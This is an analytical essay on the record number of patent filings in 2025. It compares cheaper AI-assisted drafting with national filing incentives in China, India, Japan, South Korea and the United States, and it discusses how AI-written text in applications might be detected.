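The effect on filings depends on how strongly applicants respond to cost. Economists measure this response as a price elasticity, the percentage change in demand when the price rises by 1%. In *On the Price Elasticity of Demand for Patents* (2012), Gaétan de Rassenfosse and Bruno van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie estimated an elasticity of about −0.3 from the official fees of the European, American and Japanese patent offices, which means that applications fall by about 3% when fees rise by 10%.

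Suppose that drafting makes up 70% of the cost of an application and that AI halves it. With drafting at $10,000, the total falls from about $14,300 to $9,300, or by 35%. If the elasticity of −0.3 applies to the whole cost, the number of applications is multiplied by 0.65 to the power of −0.3, which is about 1.14. Filings would rise by 14% if everyone adopted AI drafting. (Simply multiplying 35% by 0.3 gives 10.5%, but that shortcut works only for small changes in price.)

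Applying the estimate to drafting is an assumption, because de Rassenfosse and van Pottelsberghe studied only fees, which are part of what applicants pay. If fees make up the remaining 30% of the cost, a 10% increase in fees raises the total by 3%. Applications fall by 3% in response, so the elasticity for total cost is −1. At that elasticity, halving the drafting cost would raise filings by 54%.

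Other assumptions lower the result. Law firms may keep part of the saving as profit. Applicants also pay for examination, translations and renewals, so drafting is a smaller share of a patent's lifetime cost.

| Assumption | Fall in total cost | Increase in applications if everyone adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting is 70% of the cost; elasticity −0.3 | 35% | 14% |
| The same, but law firms keep half the saving | 17.5% | 6% |
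| Drafting is 30% of the lifetime cost; elasticity −0.3 | 15% | 5% |
| Drafting is 70% of the cost; elasticity −1 | 35% | 54% |

The rate of adoption matters as much as these numbers. An applicant who starts using AI files more from then on, but this adds to growth only once. In the 14% case, if applicants behind a tenth of the world's filings adopted AI drafting during 2025, they would add about 51,000 applications, nearly a quarter of that year's increase of 220,000. To explain the whole increase, applicants behind 43% of filings would have had to switch in a single year. That seems very unlikely, because AI drafts in early 2025 still needed so much correction.

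Surveys of whether attorneys use AI cannot show whether it makes applications easier to produce. An attorney who uses a chatbot to tidy an email would answer yes, and so would one who uses AI to halve the time spent on every description, but only the second use makes applications noticeably cheaper.

### Ideas, fees and budgets

Many patent managers would object that writing isn't what limits how many applications companies file. The lock company would still have only one new lock to patent if drafting were free. Official fees don't depend on how the applicant writes the text, and large companies set annual patent budgets.

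A fixed budget limits filings less than it seems to, because if each application costs 35% less, the same money pays for 54% more applications. A budget holds filings down only if the company sets it as a number of applications, or if the finance department takes the savings. Fees are a firmer limit. In the example, $4,300 of the cost would remain even if drafting were free, and most of that would be fees. The company also pays further fees later for every application it pursues.

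Whether ideas are scarce depends on what counts as an idea. Son's 630 inventions suggest that a determined person with a chatbot can produce many ideas if few of them have to be good. Finding out which ones work takes longer, so a backlog may build up if AI suggests ideas faster than engineers and scientists can test them.

Such a backlog could raise patent filings in some fields and hold them back in others. Applicants can usually seek a patent on an untested idea for a lock or a piece of software without building it, as long as they describe it well enough for others to build. A drug company generally needs laboratory results to show that a compound does what the application claims, so it has to test its ideas before filing. If cheaper drafting is raising filings, the increase should be largest for software and simple mechanical products, and smallest for medicines.

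## The view that national policies explain the growth

Applicants in the United States filed fewer patent applications in 2025 than in 2024, even though many of the leading AI companies are American and American patent attorneys had early access to their products. That decline would be surprising if AI were the main cause of the record. Most of the growth came from China, Japan, India and South Korea. China and India in particular have spent years rewarding companies and universities for filing, and those rewards might have produced much of the record even without AI.

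### Growth by country

The table divides the increase by origin. The 2025 figures are from WIPI 2026, as quoted by Xinhua, and most of the 2024 figures are from WIPO's *Patents highlights*, part of the previous edition. India's 2024 figure is calculated from its growth rate.

WIPO rounds its totals for China to 1.8 million and 1.9 million, so the actual increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 200,000. The table therefore uses exact counts from the Chinese patent office, as reported in China IP Law Update's *China 2025 Patent Filing Trends*. These counts cover only applications that Chinese applicants filed in China.

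| Origin | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Share of the 220,000 increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (home filings only) | 1,672,001 | 1,774,890 | +102,889 (+6.2%) | 47% |
| Japan | 419,132 | 466,301 | +47,169 (+11.3%) | 21% |
| India | about 76,500 | 105,163 | about +28,700 (+37.5%) | 13% |
| South Korea | 295,722 | 319,210 | +23,488 (+7.9%) | 11% |
| Germany | 133,485 | 132,714 | −771 (−0.6%) | −0.4% |
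| United States | 501,831 | 489,766 | −12,065 (−2.4%) | −5% |

Together the six countries added about 189,000 applications. The other 31,000 or so came from the rest of the world, from Chinese applicants filing abroad, and from applications whose origin the receiving office did not report. About 20,600 applications were of unknown origin in 2024, and WIPO describes its counts by origin as a baseline. Leaving out China's foreign filings makes little difference. They grew by 2.8% to 123,714 in 2024, and another year at that rate would add about 3,500.

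China and India, the two countries with the best-known rewards for filing, account for 60% of the increase. Their policies could explain at most that share, since some of those applicants would have filed anyway.

The concentration in Asia is much older than GenAI. WIPO counted 0.95 million new patent families worldwide in 2008 and 2.17 million in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Over the same period, families from Chinese applicants rose from about 165,800 to around 1.5 million, while the total from all other applicants fell.

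### Chinese targets, subsidies and tax status

Shanghai began subsidising patent applications in 1999, and within about a decade most Chinese provinces had similar schemes. The schemes typically repaid some or all of the official fees, and some added a bonus when the patent was granted. Where the payments exceeded the cost of applying, a company could profit by applying to patent an invention it never meant to use.

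National targets gave local officials a reason to subsidize patents. The five-year plan for 2011 to 2015 set a target of 3.3 invention patents per 10,000 people. ("Invention patent" is the Chinese term for an ordinary patent, as opposed to a utility model.) Provinces and cities set their own targets, and subsidies were an easy way to reach them.

The tax system offers a larger reward. A company that qualifies as a "high and new technology enterprise" pays corporate income tax at 15% instead of the usual 25%, so a firm with a taxable profit of 10 million yuan saves a million yuan a year. To qualify, a company must own intellectual property in the technology behind its main products. Under rules from 2016, intellectual property is worth up to 30 of the 100 points in the assessment, and the company needs more than 70 to pass. The status lasts three years, and a company that reapplies can use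 the same invention patent again but not the same utility model.

The government has since withdrawn part of this system. In January 2021 the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), which runs the patent office, told local governments to stop subsidising applications by the end of that June. They could still support granted patents, but had to reduce the payments each year and end them before 2025. CNIPA also tightened its rules against abnormal applications.

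Subsidies can't be the whole explanation. If they had been holding filings up, filings should have dropped once the subsidies ended, but Chinese applicants filed 32% more invention applications at home in 2025 than in 2020. The record year was also the first in which no subsidies should have remained under CNIPA's timetable.

But the tax break remained, and the national target changed form. The plan for 2021 to 2025 aimed for 12 "high-value" invention patents per 10,000 people, and the country reached 16, according to Cao (2026) in *China reports rise in patents and stronger IP enforcement*. The new target counts patents in force rather than applications, which should discourage filings that have no chance of success. But it still encourages applications, since every patent requires one, and its definition of high value is generous. It includes any patent in a "strategic emerging industry",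 any with a foreign counterpart, and any kept in force for more than ten years. According to Xinhua's *Chinese Mainland Reaches 2.29 mln High-Value Invention Patents in IP Quality Pursuit* (2026), 2.29 million of 5.32 million invention patents, or 43%, counted as high-value at the end of 2025.

AI is on the list of strategic emerging industries, which gives officials who want to meet the target a reason to encourage AI patents and applicants a reason to describe their inventions as AI. China-based inventors accounted for about three-quarters of the GenAI families published in 2024 and 2025, so policy may also have contributed to some of the growth that seems to result from AI research.

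A shift away from utility models may explain more of the 2025 increase than any reward does. Chinese utility model applications fell by 16.8% in 2025, or about 535,000, to 2.65 million. Utility models had become harder to obtain in January 2024, when CNIPA's examiners began checking them for an obvious lack of inventiveness. An applicant who can no longer count on a quick utility model may apply for an invention patent instead, and WIPO's patent total includes invention applications but not utility models. If applicants had redirected one in five of the 535,000 applications to invention patents, that would account for China's entire increase in invention applications.

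The true proportion is probably lower. Chinese law lets applicants file for a utility model and an invention patent on the same invention on the same day, and those who drop the utility model from such a pair add nothing to the patent total. Many of the missing applications may also have had too little substance to be worth refiling. In the year of the world record, invention and utility model applications together fell from about 5.0 million to 4.6 million, so by that measure demand in China for protection of technical inventions shrank.

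Applicants from outside China filed about 152,600 invention applications there in 2025, some 3,600 fewer than the year before, as calculated from China IP Law Update's figures. CNIPA has cut its average examination time from 20 months at the end of 2020 to 15, which makes applying more attractive to everyone, but the growth came only from Chinese applicants. That fits both rewards available only to Chinese companies, such as the tax status, and a general increase in Chinese research.

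There is good evidence for increased research as an explanation of the growth. *Increased R&D spend by China, Korea, shows up in global patent data* (Ritti, 2026) links research spending to the growth in international (PCT) applications. Chinese PCT applications rose by 5.3% in 2025, from 69,991 to 73,718 (WIPO, 2026). If domestic filings had grown at that rate, China would have added about 89,000 applications, compared with the 103,000 it actually added.

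International applications are expensive, so companies seldom file them just to qualify for a tax break. But China rewards international applications too, because it counts a patent with a foreign counterpart as high-value. A quarter of the increase came from Huawei, the telecommunications company, whose applications rose from 6,600 to 7,523. Huawei's research laboratories explain that rise better than any local subsidy does, but the thousands of small firms that need patents for their tax status may have behaved differently.

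### Indian universities and individuals

Applicants from India file far fewer applications than those from China, but their filings grew much faster. In September 2021 the Indian government cut patent fees for educational institutions by 80%, to the level individuals and start-ups already paid. A university that files online pays a basic fee of 1,600 rupees, less than $20, while a large company pays 8,000.

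De Rassenfosse and van Pottelsberghe estimate that the elasticity of applications with respect to fees is −0.3. At that elasticity, an 80% fee cut would multiply university filings by 0.2 to the power of −0.3, or about 1.6, a rise of about 60%. The estimate may not hold in India or for such a large cut, but the calculation suggests that the fee reduction mattered.

Universities also compete for places in the National Institutional Ranking Framework, which India's education ministry has published since 2016. In its lists for universities and engineering colleges, patents have been worth about 4.5% of the total score. A third of that is for applications that the patent office has published, even if it never grants them. The office usually publishes an application after 18 months, but will do so within about a month if the applicant asks. A university can therefore earn ranking points long before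 an examiner has read its application. Even these few points can move a college several places in the middle of the list, where scores are close.

According to WIPO, residents' share of applications at the Indian office rose from 28.1% in 2014 to 60.1% in 2024. More detail about the applicants is available for one small field, Ayush, the government's name for Ayurveda, yoga, homeopathy and other traditional medicine. According to IANS's *Ayush patent filings in India surge eightfold over decade* (2026), individuals filed 2,113 of the 4,077 Ayush applications made between the financial years 2014–15 and 2025–26. Educational institutions filed 995, and companies and similar organizations 700.

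The office had granted about 9% of the educational institutions' applications and 25% of the companies'. Some of that gap may be due to timing, because universities may have filed more of their applications recently, and recent applications are still waiting for a decision. Still, one would expect a low rate if universities were filing for the ranking.

The fee cut explains the yearly Ayush figures less well. Applications peaked at 606 in 2022–23, the first full financial year after the cut, then fell to 299 the next year, although the lower fees still applied. They were back up to 590 in 2025–26. Traditional medicine is also an unusual field, with few large companies and many individual practitioners, so its figures are weak evidence of how many of India's 105,163 applications came from universities.

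International filings offer better evidence for the country as a whole. According to WIPO, India's PCT applications fell by almost a third, from 4,543 in 2024 to 3,070 in 2025, while total Indian filings rose by more than a third. Ranking points and low domestic fees give applicants no reason to pay for protection overseas. The gap could narrow later, because applicants have a year after the first filing to submit a PCT application. But Indian filings had already grown by 19.1% in 2024, and those applications had time to appear in the 2025 PCT figures.

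India's filings grew by double digits every year from 2019 to 2024, so AI is unlikely to have started the growth. If filings had grown by 19.1% again in 2025, India would have added about 14,600 applications, but it added about 28,700. Neither the fee reduction nor the ranking was new enough to explain the difference by itself.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan is harder to explain by policy, because it contributed a fifth of the world increase and has no comparable system of rewards for filing. The Japanese office received 306,855 applications in 2024, only 2.2% more than in 2023. IP5 Offices' *Key IP5 Statistical Indicators 2025* (2026), which contains preliminary statistics from the five largest patent offices, gives a total of 358,317 that corresponds to Japan. That is an increase of about 51,500, or 17%, over 2024. Filings at the office had been drifting downward since the early 2000s.

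The increase at the Japanese office exceeds the 47,169 extra applications that Japanese applicants filed worldwide, so nearly all of those were probably domestic. Japanese applicants filed about 237,000 applications at home in 2024, so another 47,000 would mean growth of 20%. Their PCT applications fell by 1%, to 47,922, so the increase does not seem to reflect a new push into foreign markets.

One new policy has roughly the right timing. In April 2025 Japan introduced an "innovation box", which lets companies deduct 30% of their qualifying income from patents and AI-related software when they calculate their tax. It applies to patents obtained since April 2024, which gives companies a reason to seek new ones. But the deduction covers income from licensing or selling the rights, not from selling products that use them. Most patents earn no such income, so the measure seems unlikely to produce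 tens of thousands of extra applications within months.

A few very large applicants could account for more. MaxVal's *2025 Patent Publication Trends* credits SoftBank with more than 10,000 AI patents, mainly in Japan. But SoftBank added to growth in 2025 only if it filed more that year than in 2024, and most of the relevant applications will not be public until late 2026 or 2027. AI, as the subject of applications or as a tool used to produce them, may explain more of Japan's increase than government policy does.

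South Korea's growth looks more like the result of industrial research. Since 2021 the government has given companies tax credits worth 30% or more of their spending on research in "national strategic technologies", which include semiconductors and batteries. Companies get these credits whether or not they apply for a patent, so the applications that follow are more likely to describe new work than those encouraged by a filing subsidy.

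South Korea's PCT applications rose by 4.9% to 25,016. In WIPO's (2026) list of the largest applicants, the battery maker LG Energy Solution went from 1,452 applications to 1,958, an increase equal to more than two-fifths of the country's. LG Electronics added 317 and Samsung Electronics only 58. Battery engineers may use AI to look for materials, but demand for electric cars and energy storage gives their employers plenty of reason to file more applications even without AI.

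### Higher fees in the United States

American policy, by contrast, made patent applications more expensive. On 19 January 2025 the United States Patent and Trademark Office raised the total basic charge for filing, searching and examining a patent application by about 10% for large companies, from $1,820 to $2,000. Small companies and individuals pay less. The office also raised the fee for each claim beyond the twentieth from $100 to $200.

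Another new charge applies to continuing applications, in which an applicant files further claims based on an earlier application. The applicant pays an extra $2,700 if filing more than six years after the earliest application relied on, and $4,000 if filing more than nine years after it. With these charges, the American office was raising the price of long lists of claims and repeated filings, both of which AI drafting makes easier to write.

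With an elasticity of −0.3, a 10% increase in fees would reduce applications by about 3%. Applications by Americans fell by 2.4%, which seems to match very well. However, they had fallen by 3.7% in 2024, before the increase, and WIPO found that the main reason was a drop in applications abroad, which American fees don't affect. The American office's own total, which includes foreign applicants who pay the same fees, rose from 603,194 in 2024 to 608,876 in the IP5 Offices' preliminary figures. (The 9% fall that IFI CLAIMS reported is a different matter, because a data company can count only applications that are already public, most of them from earlier years.)

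Higher fees may have slowed the growth of that total, and some companies probably filed in December or early January to avoid them. PCT applications from American applicants fell by 3% to 52,617, but that decline has other causes too. The chip designer Qualcomm filed 621 fewer, which accounts for nearly two-fifths of the drop.

The American figures show that access to good AI tools was not enough to produce growth, though filings might have fallen further without AI drafting. Applicants in China and India had rewards for filing that American companies lacked.

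### Old policies and faster growth

Most of these policies were in place well before 2025. A tax break from 2008 can keep filings high, but it can't by itself explain why they grew faster in 2025 than in 2024. Old policies sometimes take effect slowly, as more companies and universities learn about them, though that usually produces steady growth rather than a sudden jump.

The objection is most serious for China. Chinese applicants filed about 150,000 more applications at home in 2024 than in the previous year, but only 103,000 more in 2025, so China contributed less to world growth than it had the year before. The faster growth came from other countries. Japan's increase was about 43,000 applications larger in 2025 than in 2024, and India's and South Korea's were each about 16,000 larger. American filings also fell by less than before. Chinese incentives help explain the size of the world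 total and may account for a good part of the 2025 increase, but they can't explain why growth reached its highest rate in nearly a decade.

India had the right incentives and faster growth, but no major new reward for filing in 2025. AI could have made the existing rewards cheaper to obtain. Suppose an attorney charges an Indian college 30,000 rupees to draft an application, and the college thinks a published application is worth 20,000 rupees to its ranking. At the old fee of 8,000 rupees, applying costs 38,000 rupees. The fee reduction alone lowers the cost to 31,600 rupees. An AI tool that halves the drafting cost lowers it to 23,000 rupees at the old fee. Either way, applying still costs more than it is worth to the college. The fee reduction and the AI tool together lower the cost to 16,600 rupees, which makes applying worthwhile.

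The prices in this example are assumptions, but the reasoning applies wherever official fees are low and the reward for filing is modest. It applies less to a Chinese company that could save a million yuan in tax. Such a company would willingly pay an attorney, so it probably filed as many applications as it needed before language models could help. Cheaper drafting should therefore matter more to Indian colleges than to Chinese firms that file to protect a tax status.

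The Indian college would not have filed its additional application if either the fee reduction or AI had been missing, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the application is due to each. An estimate of how many applications would disappear without the fee reduction would include it, and so would an estimate of how many would disappear without AI. The shares of growth attributed to policy and to AI could therefore add up to more than 100%, even if both estimates were correct.

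## Which explanation fits the pattern of filings

Estimates of how much each cause contributed can overlap, so another approach is to work out where growth should appear if a particular cause is at work, then check whether it appears there. Two economists used this approach to study an earlier surge in patents.

### The American surge of the 1980s and 1990s

From 1900 to 1980, American inventors filed between 40,000 and 80,000 patent applications a year in the United States. The number rose to about 120,000 in the decade to 1995. Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner tried to find out why in a working paper, *Stronger Protection or Technological Revolution*, which the US National Bureau of Economic Research summarized under the same title in 1998.

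The pattern of filings doesn't fit the explanation many people gave for the increase, which was a new court. Congress set up the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in 1982 to hear patent appeals, and it had a reputation for favouring patent owners. If the court had made American patents more valuable, foreign inventors should have wanted more of them too, and the United States should have gained ground on other countries as a place to file. The United States did not gain ground, and the biggest jump was among American inventors, who were filing more both at home and abroad.

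Small firms' filings rose about as fast as large companies' did, and the share of new and infrequent applicants went up. This counted against another theory, that large companies with big patent departments had lobbied for the reforms and were exploiting them. Patenting had also risen fairly evenly across industries, so the surge did not come from a single new technology such as biotechnology or software. Kortum and Lerner concluded that American companies were managing research better, doing more applied work and using more information technology in research.

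They reached this answer largely by elimination, which works only if the list of candidate explanations is complete. Elimination can also rule out a cause that contributed but wasn't the main one. Cook (2007), in *On Understanding the Increase in U.S. Patent Litigation*, tested court outcomes and research productivity together and found that both had contributed, though to the growth in lawsuits rather than applications.

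### What each explanation predicts

Kortum and Lerner's comparisons apply to 2025 with few changes. Comparing filings by the cost of the filing route and by the type of right would also be useful, because AI drafting affects some costs and some rights more than others.

| Comparison | More AI inventions | Easier applications | National policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing route | Growth at home and abroad | Growth mostly in cheap routes | Growth mostly at home |
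| Type of right | Patents | Patents, trademarks and designs | Whichever right earns a reward |
| Technology | Computing and fields adopting AI | Many fields, medicines least | Fields the government favours |
| Applicant | Organizations that do research | Individuals, small firms, people without attorneys | Whoever qualifies for the reward |

Some of these explanations predict the same pattern. Cheap drafting and government rewards should both increase inexpensive domestic applications, so comparing applications by cost can't distinguish between them. An even rise across technologies could come from AI drafting or from AI speeding up research in every field, much as Kortum and Lerner thought information technology had done.

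### Cheap and expensive routes

WIPO counted 275,900 international (PCT) applications in 2025, only 0.7% more than in 2024, while patent applications of all kinds rose 6%. A PCT applicant pays for an international filing and search, and later for translations and national fees in each country. AI drafting doesn't reduce the official fees, and the applicant has usually already written most of the text for the first application at home.

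The comparison isn't quite fair, because most of the PCT applications of 2025 concern inventions that applicants first filed for in 2024, when patent applications worldwide grew by 4.9%. But 0.7% is low even compared with that figure. The PCT total for 2026 will better indicate how many inventions from the record year applicants thought worth protecting abroad.

Kortum and Lerner took growth in filings both at home and abroad as a sign of more innovation. China and South Korea come close to that pattern, since their PCT applications grew by around 5% and their total filings grew somewhat faster. Japan and India don't fit it, because their PCT applications fell while their total filings jumped.

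India's totals may make this look more significant than it is. 加藤 (2026), in *2025年の PCT出願件数統計*, a newsletter from a Japanese patent firm, passes on information that Indian start-ups, small companies and universities have learned to save money by filing only in India, or by applying directly in Europe and the United States. Jio Platforms, an Indian telecommunications group, may matter even more. It had 971 more PCT applications published in 2025 than the year before. Publication usually comes about six months after a PCT filing, so Jio probably filed many of them in 2024. If it filed far fewer in 2025, that could account for much of India's fall of nearly 1,500.

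Europe is a closer comparison because applicants there can choose between a national office and the European Patent Office (EPO), which costs more but can lead to protection in dozens of countries. According to the EPO's *Demand for European patents in 2025 exceeded 200 000 for first time*, applications from its member states rose only 0.4%. The law firm EIP found much faster growth, from about 4% to almost 40%, at all seven national offices it looked at, in Germany, France, Italy, Sweden, Austria, Spain and Norway. EIP's *National offices report increases in national patent applications throughout Europe* (2026) calls this a clear departure from a slow decline that began around 2014.

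Both sets of figures cover the same economies and technologies, so the gap probably comes from cost or from who is applying. Timing may explain part of it, since many companies file nationally first and at the EPO a year later. There are also local causes. In 2023, Italy changed its law so that universities, rather than professors, own inventions made at universities, and Italian universities have since filed more. The European Union fund that helps small businesses with their costs is a poor explanation for a sudden rise in 2025, because it has run for five years.

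The slow growth of expensive routes counts against a wave of valuable inventions as the cause of the record number of filings. It is weaker evidence against a boom in AI inventions, because applicants had sought protection in more than one jurisdiction for only about 9% of recently published GenAI patent families. An AI boom consisting mainly of Chinese applications for the Chinese market would hardly show up in the PCT figures. Cheap drafting and national rewards both fit the pattern better.

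### Trademarks and designs

The growth in trademark filings was also domestic. Filings worldwide rose 4.1% in 2025, but new applications under the Madrid System, WIPO's system for registering trademarks in several countries, fell 1.5% to 64,150. Companies were still interested in foreign markets. Salvador (2026), in *Businesses sought to extend more existing trademarks abroad*, reports that requests to extend existing international registrations to more countries rose 2.5% to 68,264.

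Trademark applications rose 17% in Finland, according to PRS's *Statistik över varumärken 2025*, and 13% in Austria, according to BMIMI's *Austria is inventing significantly more again*. The Norwegian patent office's *Årsrapport 2025* shows a 26% rise among Norwegian applicants, while foreign applications hardly changed. This is roughly what one would expect if AI were helping small businesses name products and apply for trademarks locally.

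However, an ordinary recovery would look much the same. Norwegian applicants filed 3,910 trademark applications in 2021 and 3,948 in 2025, so the jump only reversed the slump in between. Austria's increase was its first since 2021. If AI had made brands much easier to create and register, filings should by now have risen well above their earlier level. Trademark filings are therefore only weak evidence that AI is increasing filings by making applications easier.

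Designs are clearer evidence against this explanation. The number filed fell by 4.3%, or about 69,000, even though image generators were available. But design applications may already have been so simple that AI could do little to make them easier to prepare.

A stricter Chinese rule could also have hidden an increase in design filings elsewhere. Since January 2024, Chinese examiners have been able to reject designs that are obviously too similar to existing ones, under the same reform that made utility models harder to obtain. China receives roughly half of the designs filed worldwide, so a fall of 8 or 9% there would account for the whole decline. But the number of designs worldwide still grew in 2024, the rule's first year, so any effect would have to have been delayed. The explanation is plausible, but it needs evidence that Chinese applicants filed fewer designs because of the rule.

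Chinese companies had plenty of new designs for export. Their applications under the Hague System, WIPO's international route for designs, included 5,911 designs, 21.4% more than in 2024. The Hague total rose 5.2% to a record 28,588. That is a tiny share of the roughly 1.5 million designs filed worldwide, but the international route grew while the worldwide total shrank, the reverse of the pattern for patents and trademarks. A change in what Chinese applicants file at home could explain this, while the ease of making images with AI is harder to square with it.

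### Technology

Growth in applications in 2024, before the record year, was almost certainly not confined to computing. Computer technology made up 13% of published applications, or about 480,000 if the same share held for all filings. To account for the whole increase of 173,000 that year, the field would have had to grow by more than half. Green technologies added about 50,000 applications, equal to more than a quarter of the increase, although the comparison is rough and some green inventions also use AI.

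International applications better support the view that digital inventions are driving growth. Digital communication and semiconductors grew fastest among the ten largest fields in 2025, at 6.1% each. Digital communication accounts for 11.1% of published PCT applications, so its growth alone would raise the total by about 0.6%, nearly as much as the whole PCT system grew. But telecommunications companies such as Huawei, Nokia and NTT Docomo accounted for much of the increase, and they have long patented heavily whenever a new generation of mobile networks approaches. AI may have increased demand for faster networks without being the reason for most of these applications.

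Germany has a similar mix. heise online's *Patent Boom 2025* reports that applications at the German office rose 4.7% to 62,050, with particularly strong growth in computing and digital networking. Applications for electric drives also rose, so electric cars as well as AI may explain the increase.

None of this evidence properly tests whether cheaper drafting explains the pattern of filings. Comparing filings for software and simple mechanical products with filings for medicines would test it, but worldwide figures by technology for 2025 are not yet available.

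Even then, it will be hard to separate applications about AI from applications produced with AI. Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025), by the Australian patent attorney Mark Summerfield, looked at the titles of applications from frequent filers who don't use an attorney and found that AI and quantum technology, sometimes combined, were among their favourite subjects. Someone who asks a chatbot for an AI invention and has it write the application adds to the count of AI patent applications, but that increase doesn't come from larger research budgets at laboratories.

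### Individuals and small firms

The best evidence for AI drafting comes from people who file without an attorney. In Australia, applicants can start with a provisional application, which is cheap, secures a filing date for a year and isn't examined by the office. Between January and October 2025, unrepresented applicants filed 2,563 of these, up from 993 in the same months of 2024. Attorneys filed 2,416, slightly fewer than a year earlier. Summerfield found no other year since 1995 in which unrepresented applicants had filed more provisionals than attorneys.

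Most of the applicants were new. The applications named 1,121 people and 349 companies that had not appeared on any Australian application since 2010. One company, Nuwey, registered on 12 December and filed 158 provisional applications by the end of the month, all naming the same human inventor. It is hard to imagine one person writing about eight applications a day unaided.

Standard applications, the more expensive kind that can lead to a patent, fell by 0.4% over the year to 30,327, according to Patentology's *Patent Filing Trends in 2025 Show Impact of AI* (2026). Provisional applications, the cheapest kind, boomed in the same country and year. AI explains this difference better than a new reward for filing or a surge in research would. But provisional applications are secret, so Summerfield could not read them, and his case rests on timing and the lack of another plausible cause.

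WIPO's patent total generally leaves out provisionals, so this boom would affect the record only when the applicants file standard applications. Unrepresented applicants filed 559 standard applications in the first ten months of 2025, up from 373 a year earlier. The extra 186 equal 0.75% of all the standard applications Summerfield counted for those months of 2024. An extra 0.75% at every office would have added about 27,500 applications, an eighth of the worldwide increase in 2025. Australia may be a poor guide, because foreign companies with attorneys file most of its applications. Individuals probably file a larger share at offices with mainly domestic applicants.

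Norway shows an effect on applications that WIPO does count. First patent applications from Norwegian applicants rose from 740 to 1,125, and the whole increase came in the second half of the year. If applicants normally file evenly through the year, filings in those six months roughly doubled. Patentstyret believes that more individuals and small companies are using language models to write their applications. It notes that professional advisers have had such tools for several years, and says the change is that private applicants now use them directly. The timing also fits the release of better models in the summer of 2025.

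In Sweden, national applications rose 13.6% to 2,441, most noticeably among individuals and smaller companies, and EIP reports that the number of applicants without representatives doubled. PRV's *Årsredovisning 2025*, the Swedish office's annual report, says that a new online filing service introduced on 11 September probably contributed to the rise. Applicants used it for 417 applications by the end of the year. But the office adds that attorneys and companies use the service frequently, so the service doesn't explain very well why so many people without attorneys applied.

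Easier filing can also increase applications without AI. Individuals in Saudi Arabia filed 102% more patent applications in 2025, and IIPLA's *Saudi Arabia records 102% surge in individual patent filings in 2025* reports that the authorities credited simpler digital procedures for the growth in direct filing. But the authorities have an obvious reason to credit their own reforms.

Finland's filings are hard to explain if AI caused the Nordic increases. Finns can use the same chatbots as Swedes and Norwegians, but PRS's *Statistik över inhemska patentansökningar 2025* shows that national patent applications fell by 164 to 1,665, or about 9%. The United States also fits this explanation poorly. Its patent office director, John Squires (2026), told Congress that new patent filings rose only 2% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Either few American individuals moved beyond provisional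 applications, or larger applicants filed less and offset the increase from individuals.

The increases in Germany, Sweden, Norway and Austria also total only about 3,600 applications, less than 2% of the worldwide increase, and AI surely didn't cause all of them. Individuals using chatbots are changing the work of some small offices, but to explain the record number of filings, they would have to be filing on a far larger scale in Asia, where most of the growth was.

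### One month in Japan

Japan's growth had a different source. The Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026) lists 30,507 patent applications received in November 2025 and 82,188 in December.

Japanese patent and utility model applications combined were 166.6% higher in December than a year earlier, an increase of about 51,600. The increase for the whole year was also about 51,600, so filings did not grow from January to November.

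The surge at one office in one month equals nearly a quarter of the 220,000 additional applications worldwide in 2025. WIPO's "fastest climb in nearly a decade" depends on that surge, because without it world growth would have been about 4.6% instead of 6%, close to the 4.9% recorded in 2024.

Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* (2026) calls the surge unusual but gives no cause. Thousands of attorneys gradually adopting AI tools would not produce a jump like this, and neither would a tax deduction that had been available since April. A deadline that affected everyone, such as a fee increase, could produce one. But by Kortum and Lerner's reasoning, it should also have drawn in foreign applicants, and applications from abroad rose by only about 1,000 over the year, according to the EU-Japan Centre.

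That leaves one or a few very large Japanese applicants as the most likely source. SoftBank is an obvious candidate because it filed applications en masse in 2023 and searched for ideas in 2025, but the monthly statistics don't include applicants' names. Whoever was responsible filed about 1,700 extra applications a day, a hundred times SoftBank's pace in 2023. Writing that many separate applications in a short time would be very hard without AI, although a company could also have stockpiled drafts for months or split a smaller number of texts into many applications.

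If AI did write these applications, the strongest support for the easier-applications view would come from a mass filer, not from the individuals and small firms that easier applications seem to favour. The applications will probably become public in mid-2027, and readers will then be able to see how similar they are to one another and whether they are also about AI.

### Looking for AI in the text

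A more direct test would be to read applications and estimate how many contain AI-written text. No published study appears to have done this for patents or trademarks as a whole. *A statistical approach of distinguishing patent abstracts* (2026) comes closest. It compared 500 abstracts from Taiwanese applications filed in 2020, before ChatGPT, with counterparts that ChatGPT wrote from the titles or the original abstracts. A few measures, such as how varied the vocabulary was, distinguished the two groups about as well as a BERT-based model. According to the study, the differences reflect its controlled conditions. Text that an attorney has edited, or that a newer model wrote, may look quite different, so the results can't be used to estimate the share of real applications that contain AI-written text.

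Researchers have made such estimates for other kinds of writing. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) measured changes in word frequencies in the full texts of open-access biomedical papers. By the end of 2025, 89% of papers used words typical of language models more often than would be expected without AI. Authors used AI about twice as often for discussion paragraphs (68%) as for methods paragraphs (32%). If patents are similar, AI use should be most noticeable in background passages and least noticeable in technical detail.

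*LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (2026) obtained much lower figures from the abstracts of research grants. It counted marker words that language models overuse. Because some people have always written that way, it used abstracts from before ChatGPT as a baseline. If 5% of the older abstracts exceeded a certain density of marker words and 12% of the newer ones did, only the additional 7% would count as evidence of AI. The study estimated that 4.0 to 8.4% of abstracts funded by the US National Science Foundation had substantial AI assistance, compared with 2.8 to 6.8% at the British funding agency UKRI and 1.4 to 3.7% at the US National Institutes of Health. It treats these as lower bounds.

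The 89% and the 4 to 8% can both be right because the first is the share of long papers with any detectable trace, while the second is the share of short abstracts with an unusually strong one. A headline about "AI-written patents" could be based on either kind of number.

Marker words also go out of date. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that several of the best-known ones became rarer in 2024, once people knew them as signs of AI, while less conspicuous words such as "significant" kept spreading. People may also adopt marker words in their own writing and speech. An old word list can therefore miss recent AI text and flag human text.

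False positives matter most when AI use is rare. If AI wrote 10% of applications, and a detector caught 90% of those but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would flag 13.5% of all applications, and a third of those would be mistakes. AI use is also hard to detect in patent applications because attorneys reuse standard phrases and many applications are translations, so the baseline would have to come from older applications in the same language and field. It is even harder to detect in trademark applications, which contain little more than a name and a list of goods, often copied from an official list.

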